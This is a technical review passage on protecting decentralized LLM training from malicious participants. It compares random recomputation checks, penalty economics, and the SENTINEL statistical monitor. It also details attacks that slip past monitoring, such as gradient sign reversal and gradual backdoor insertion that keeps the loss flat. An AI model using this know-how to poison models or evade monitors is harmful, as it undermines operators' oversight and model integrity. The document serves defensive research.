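These scores cover only the forward pass, so a participant could send correct activations, earn a full score and still return false activation gradients. Several such attacks ruined the model in Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiments.

The rules for removing participants vary from run to run. An operator can remove nobody for low scores, remove everyone at or below a threshold, or remove a fixed number of the lowest scorers from a layer after every epoch. The last rule guarantees false alarms in an honest run, since someone always has the lowest score. Macrocosmos exempts newcomers who are still catching up and skips removals that would leave a layer unable to function.

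Neither Quinque and colleagues' paper nor the two guides report how many cheaters the validators caught or how many honest participants they penalized. IOTA therefore shows that an open pipeline run can use random reruns, but not how well they work.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Random checks can also discourage cheating. In INTELLECT-2, validators could check a random sample of the generated text. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that workers who don't know which outputs the validators will check have a reason to compute all of them honestly, because they earn rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. They don't calculate how large the penalty must be, but a simple comparison gives the answer.

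Suppose a participant receives a payment b for each microbatch, and computing it honestly costs c in electricity and wear. A cheater who returns made-up numbers saves c but loses the payment and pays a penalty P if a checker notices. Honest work earns b − c, and cheating earns (1 − q)b − qP on average. Honesty therefore pays better when

q(b + P) > c, or P > c/q − b.

If b is 1 cent and c is 0.8 cents, the penalty must exceed 2.2 cents at a coverage of 25 percent, 15 cents at 5 percent and 79 cents at 1 percent. At 5 percent, a cheater submits an average of twenty false results, including the first one caught, and saves 16 cents in total. The lost payment and the penalty together must exceed this saving.

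Mistakes by the checker weaken the deterrent. With a recall R and a false-alarm rate F, the condition becomes

q(R − F)(b + P) > c.

Honest participants now also risk the penalty, because a check can raise a false alarm. With 5 percent coverage, a 15-cent penalty and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, they lose 0.008 cents per microbatch on average, a small part of their 0.2-cent profit.

An operator can collect a penalty only from someone with a deposit or unpaid earnings, and volunteers may have neither. A ban barely affects a cheater who can return immediately under a new name.

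The trial period that Gorbunov and colleagues suggest for newcomers makes returning more expensive. It lasts until randomly chosen validators have approved a set number, A, of the newcomer's gradients. If n participants take part, k of them act as validators in each step and a share d is malicious, honest validators will have approved A gradients after about

A × n / (k(1 − d))

steps. With sixteen participants, seven of them malicious, and two validators per step, ten approvals take about 142 steps.

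None of this will stop someone who wants to sabotage the run. The inequality compares the penalty with the cost of honest computation, but a saboteur may be willing to lose far more than that to ruin a competitor's model. The operator then has to rely on detecting the tampering and repairing the damage.

### Attacks that need only a few iterations

The detection figures support Dolatabadi and colleagues' objection that random sampling is too slow for some attacks. With a coverage of 1/4, an attacker gets three false iterations past the checks on average before being caught. Even if half of all stage-iterations are checked, one false iteration gets through on average.

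After detecting tampering, the operator can restore a saved state from before the attack. The simplest recovery method in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* repeats only the current iteration. This is not enough when checks are random, because earlier false values have already changed the weights and the optimizer's state.

A failed check doesn't show when the tampering began. At an attack rate of 0.3 and a coverage of 1/4, the initiator would have to go back 60 iterations to be 99 percent sure of undoing all of it. If the devices save their state every 100 iterations, the nearest earlier save is another 50 iterations back on average. The devices would then repeat about 110 iterations, or 2 percent of a run of 5,000. At an attack rate of 0.05, they would repeat more than 400.

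The initiator doesn't know the attack rate, so it is safer to find the first false value directly. A checker can start from a saved state and rerun only the suspect's stage, comparing each result with the hash that the suspect published at the time. The checker needs the activations and gradients that entered the stage. For 60 iterations of four microbatches in the 8.6-billion-weight model, these take up about 40 gigabytes uncompressed, or 0.4 gigabytes with hundredfold compression.

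Rollback limits the damage from one attack, but an attacker who keeps returning can still slow the run. Suppose each attack lasts 13 iterations and forces the run to repeat 110. If the attacker can return after 142 iterations of honest work, the run loses about 71 percent of its iterations to rollbacks. If returning takes ten times as much work, the loss falls to about 8 percent.

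## Statistical monitoring in place of recomputation

Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis Research think random checks are too slow and full duplication takes too much compute. In their alternative, SENTINEL, trusted machines inspect every message between stages and flag those with unusual statistics, without recomputing anything.

### How SENTINEL works

The trusted machines, called verifiers, relay all activations and activation gradients from one stage to the next. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average m of the activations:

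m ← βm + (1 − β)h

Here h is the mean of the activations that the stage's workers have just sent. In the main experiments β is 0.9, so each new mean counts for a tenth of the average. The gradients have a separate running average, with a β of 0.8.

An honest activation is not supposed to equal this average, because it represents a particular text. SENTINEL therefore tests whether an activation is about as far from the average as honest activations usually are. It measures the distance in four ways:

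- the mean absolute difference between the two lists of numbers
- the squared difference after rescaling both lists to the same mean and spread
- the share of numbers whose sign differs from the average's
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares how the values are distributed along randomly chosen directions

For each measure, the verifier takes the distances it accepted over the past 100 steps and finds their quartiles, q₁, q₂ and q₃. It flags a message at distance Γ if

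|Γ − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁).

The multiplier k starts at 1.5 or 3, and the verifier adjusts it to keep false alarms near a target rate. For example, if the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and k is 1.5, the verifier accepts distances between 0.7 and 1.3. A message can therefore be suspicious because it is too close to the average, as well as too far from it. The verifier flags a message if the result on any one of the four measures is unusual.

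The verifier still passes a flagged activation on, so that the attacker notices nothing. Later verifiers leave that microbatch out of their statistics, and in the backward pass they replace its gradients with the running average. A worker is removed after five violations, or immediately if a distance is more than 100 times the threshold. A run of 100 clean steps cancels one violation.

SENTINEL needs both the running average and the combination of measures. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared old activations with the current mean alone, about three quarters of the workers they banned were honest, and the loss rose to 6.25. Under a mixture of attacks, the loss reached 10.27 when they used only the rescaled difference and 3.83 when they used all four measures, compared with 3.82 without attacks.

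### What SENTINEL assumes

The verifiers have to be trustworthy, and all traffic has to pass through them. They are cheap because they don't need graphics cards. Dolatabadi and colleagues put a verifier at $0.154 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker, so the 32 verifiers in their largest realistic test would add about 3 percent to the cost of its 128 workers. But Pluralis would have to bring back the relaying machines it removed from its training system.

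More than half of the workers in every stage must be honest. If a verifier flags more than half of a stage's workers at once, it assumes that the data has shifted naturally and lets training continue. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment gives every stage an honest majority, with probability at least 1 − ε, if the number of malicious workers is at most

dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε)),

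where p is the number of stages and d is the number of workers in each. For their main experiment, with 16 stages of eight workers, this formula guarantees nothing. With ε at 5 percent, it comes to −13.

If each worker in the thirteen untrusted stages had a 25 percent chance of being malicious, there would be a 79 percent chance that at least one stage lacked an honest majority. The experiment avoided this risk by placing exactly two malicious workers in each of those stages. With 30 workers per stage, that chance would fall below 4 percent.

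SENTINEL also needs a warm-up period with only honest workers, about 1,000 steps in these experiments, to establish what normal messages look like. When verification began earlier, SENTINEL banned many honest workers. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that operators commonly start a run on their own machines anyway. In their example, a 40-stage model starts training on 40 of the operator's machines, and 280 public machines join later.

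### What it catches and what it misses

The main experiment used the same 0.6-billion-parameter model and 128 workers as the undefended runs. The table shows the results on C4, where a clean run ended with a loss of 3.82. "Imitation noise" is noise with a mean and spread similar to the true value's.

| Attack | Recall | Precision | Mean iterations to a ban | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False activations** | | | | |
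| Zeros, ones, random values, imitation noise, all signs reversed, 1% or 10% of signs flipped | 100% | 100% | 6–7 | 3.81–3.84 |
| 30% of signs flipped | 100% | 89% | 71 | 3.84 |
| Output from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 89% | 13 | 3.84 |
| True value plus noise | 92% | 85% | 15 | 3.83 |
| **False activation gradients** | | | | |
| Zeros, random values, output from 100 steps earlier, true value plus noise | 100% | 100% | 1–7 | 3.82–3.83 |
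| Ones | 100% | 89% | 1 | 3.82 |
| Imitation noise | 75–79% | 100% | 102–230 | 3.94–3.97 |
| All signs reversed | 0% | – | Never | 3.89 |
| 1%, 10% or 30% of signs flipped | 0% | – | Never | 3.94–3.99 |

These are strong results for activations. SENTINEL stopped every attack that had raised the loss above 7, including the resending of old values.

Reversed gradients go undetected because honest gradients average close to zero, and 4 and −4 are equally far from 0. A number in an activation might instead average 3, and reversing a 4 would then move it from 1 away from the average to 7 away.

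On OpenWebText, SENTINEL caught a few of the workers who flipped gradient signs, but it banned many more honest workers. When attackers flipped 1 percent of signs, the reported recall and precision correspond to banning 4 of the 24 attackers and 29 honest workers.

Detection was less reliable on larger models. With four billion parameters and 176 workers, SENTINEL detected 69 percent of attackers who used a mixture of false activations, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67. On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it missed all the workers who added noise to their values. It detected every worker who sent old activations again, but with a precision of only 37.5 percent. Banning every worker in those stages would have given the same result, since 37.5 percent of them were malicious. Dolatabadi and colleagues did little tuning for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, so better settings might help.

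SENTINEL also ran on 128 separate cloud machines, with compressed messages and random routing. It caught two thirds of the attackers in a mix of activation and gradient attacks and banned no honest workers, and training did not diverge. But random routing can spread an undetected attacker's values to every verifier's running average, and the distorted averages can make honest workers look suspicious.

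### Whether the missed attacks matter

Dolatabadi and colleagues reply that attacks which evade detection have a "negligible" effect on training. Across more than 75 experiments, SENTINEL generally caught the attacks that did the most damage without a defence. None of the sign attacks it missed made training collapse.

Flipping 1 percent of gradient signs went undetected but still raised the loss on C4 from 3.82 to 3.99, or from a perplexity of 46 to 54. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since runs with different random seeds varied by less than 0.01. The increase is more than a third of the 0.47 reduction in loss from training the same model six times as long without attacks.

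The damage might also be worse in a single pipeline, where an attacker who reversed every gradient would push all the earlier stages in the wrong direction at every step.

The theoretical support for the reply is a convergence theorem. In simplified form, it states that after T steps

average of ‖∇L‖² ≤ A/T + Bζ² + Cσ².

The left side measures how far training is from a point where the loss L is flat. A, B and C are constants, σ² measures ordinary noise in the gradients, and ζ is the largest error that undetected tampering can cause in a stage's weight gradient. As training gets longer, A/T vanishes but Bζ² remains. Training is therefore only certain to approach a neighbourhood of a flat point, and the neighbourhood grows with the detection threshold τ because

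ζ = γGτ / (Λ(1 + γ)).

Here γ is the malicious share of a stage's workers, G is the factor by which later stages can amplify an error, and Λ limits how much a change in a message can alter its measured distance from the average. Doubling the threshold doubles ζ and quadruples Bζ².

The proof shows that a verifier will miss any change smaller than τ/(Λ(1 + γ)), then wrongly treats this as the largest change a verifier can miss. A larger change can also go undetected if it leaves the distance from the average the same. A reversed gradient differs from the true one by twice its length, yet SENTINEL never flagged it on C4. The theorem therefore does not explain the modest losses from sign attacks, which are an experimental result.

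Even a correct version of the theorem would not establish which model the training produces, because a model with a backdoor can also sit at a point where the loss is flat. Ersoy and colleagues prepared a backdoor in advance by training one stage of the public starting model. During the run, they added a tenth of the prepared change to that stage's weights every 25 iterations. The loss hardly moved, so a small effect on the loss does not mean the attack did little harm. Adding the change gradually also made the backdoor more durable. When they added the whole change at the start, later safety training erased the backdoor.

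Nobody has tested SENTINEL against this attack, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats they do not address. The running average would probably help the attacker, who is ready to make another alteration 25 iterations after the first. By then, with a β of 0.9, messages from before the first alteration make up only 7 percent of the average. If the first alteration goes unnoticed, the altered output becomes part of the reference.

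SENTINEL caught every attacker in a test where the attackers knew how it worked. They replaced their output with an old running average that they had shifted slightly towards a fixed target. But that average contains almost no information about the text, and without a defence the attack raised the loss to 7.78. The backdoor is much harder to detect because the attacker's stage keeps doing useful work.

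Watching the loss of individual samples would not solve the problem either. Quinque and colleagues propose CLASP, which records which workers process each sample and looks for workers whose samples have unusually high losses. They tested it only in a simple simulation where a malicious worker raised the loss by 10 percent, and left it out of IOTA's first release. A false gradient cannot raise the loss of its own sample, because the last stage has already computed that loss. Weak tampering with activations would take a long time to detect. If losses vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the simulation, an increase of 0.01 takes about 3,600 samples to reach three standard errors.

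### How the two approaches compare

The table compares SENTINEL with the design of Lu and colleagues, extended to check gradients as well as activations.

| | Recomputation on the next device | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted machines | Both ends of the pipeline | Both ends, and relays between all stages |
| Workers per stage | One is enough | Several, with an honest majority |
| Honest warm-up | Not needed | About 1,000 steps |
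| Throughput | About half | Almost unchanged |
| How attackers can defeat it | Control two neighbouring stages | Send false values with normal statistics |
| Small changes to a message | Detects those larger than the rounding tolerance | Misses many |
| Slow changes to a stage's weights | An independently updated copy exposes them | Untested, probably misses them |

SENTINEL has a clear advantage against neighbouring attackers, who can't confirm each other's false results because neither does the checking. But when more than about 60 percent of the malicious workers attacked at the same time, SENTINEL banned many more honest workers.

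In a single pipeline, SENTINEL has no independent reference, because the average for stage 3 would consist entirely of device 3's own messages. After an honest warm-up, device 3 could gradually shift that average. Lu and colleagues designed their check for single-pipeline runs. For a large run with many workers per stage, where halving the throughput would be very expensive, SENTINEL is the more practical protection against sabotage that would ruin the model.

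### Using monitoring to choose what to recompute

An operator could also monitor every message and recompute only the suspicious ones. No published system seems to do this against attackers in a pipeline, but researchers have tried it against faulty chips that produce wrong numbers without reporting an error.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits during matrix multiplications while training models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on one GPU. Their software checks for signs of a harmful weight update and repeats the latest training step if it finds any. This limited the damage effectively.

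Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that some faults are too inconspicuous for monitoring. Errors in queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier tokens a model attends to, barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage of any errors in the forward pass. Their system therefore always computes queries and keys twice. It monitors the rest of the forward pass and repeats a step only when something looks wrong. The system, including separate protection for gradients, increased running time by 1.65 to 6.76 percent.

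A chip with a temporary fault will probably get the right answer on a second attempt, but an attacker can repeat a false one, so another device has to do the recomputation. An attacker can also choose values that the monitor won't flag, such as reversed gradients, so the operator has to recompute some messages at random as well as the flagged ones. Gupta and Vaidya use random checks in data-parallel training and show that an operator can make the average amount of extra computation as small as desired by checking less often, though detection then takes longer.

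The run with 40 trusted machines and 280 public ones would suit this combination. Each stage has a trusted worker that already holds the right weights, so the operator doesn't have to copy layers for checking, and a checker cannot collude with an attacker. If the trusted workers recompute a random 5 percent of the public workers' microbatches, plus 1 percent that the monitor flags by mistake, they do the work of about 17 machines, or about 5 percent of the run's capacity.

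SENTINEL would immediately keep the most destructive values out of the weight updates, which random checks alone cannot do. The random checks would catch workers who reversed gradients, an attack that SENTINEL misses. Recomputation would also clear honest workers whom SENTINEL had wrongly flagged before they were removed.
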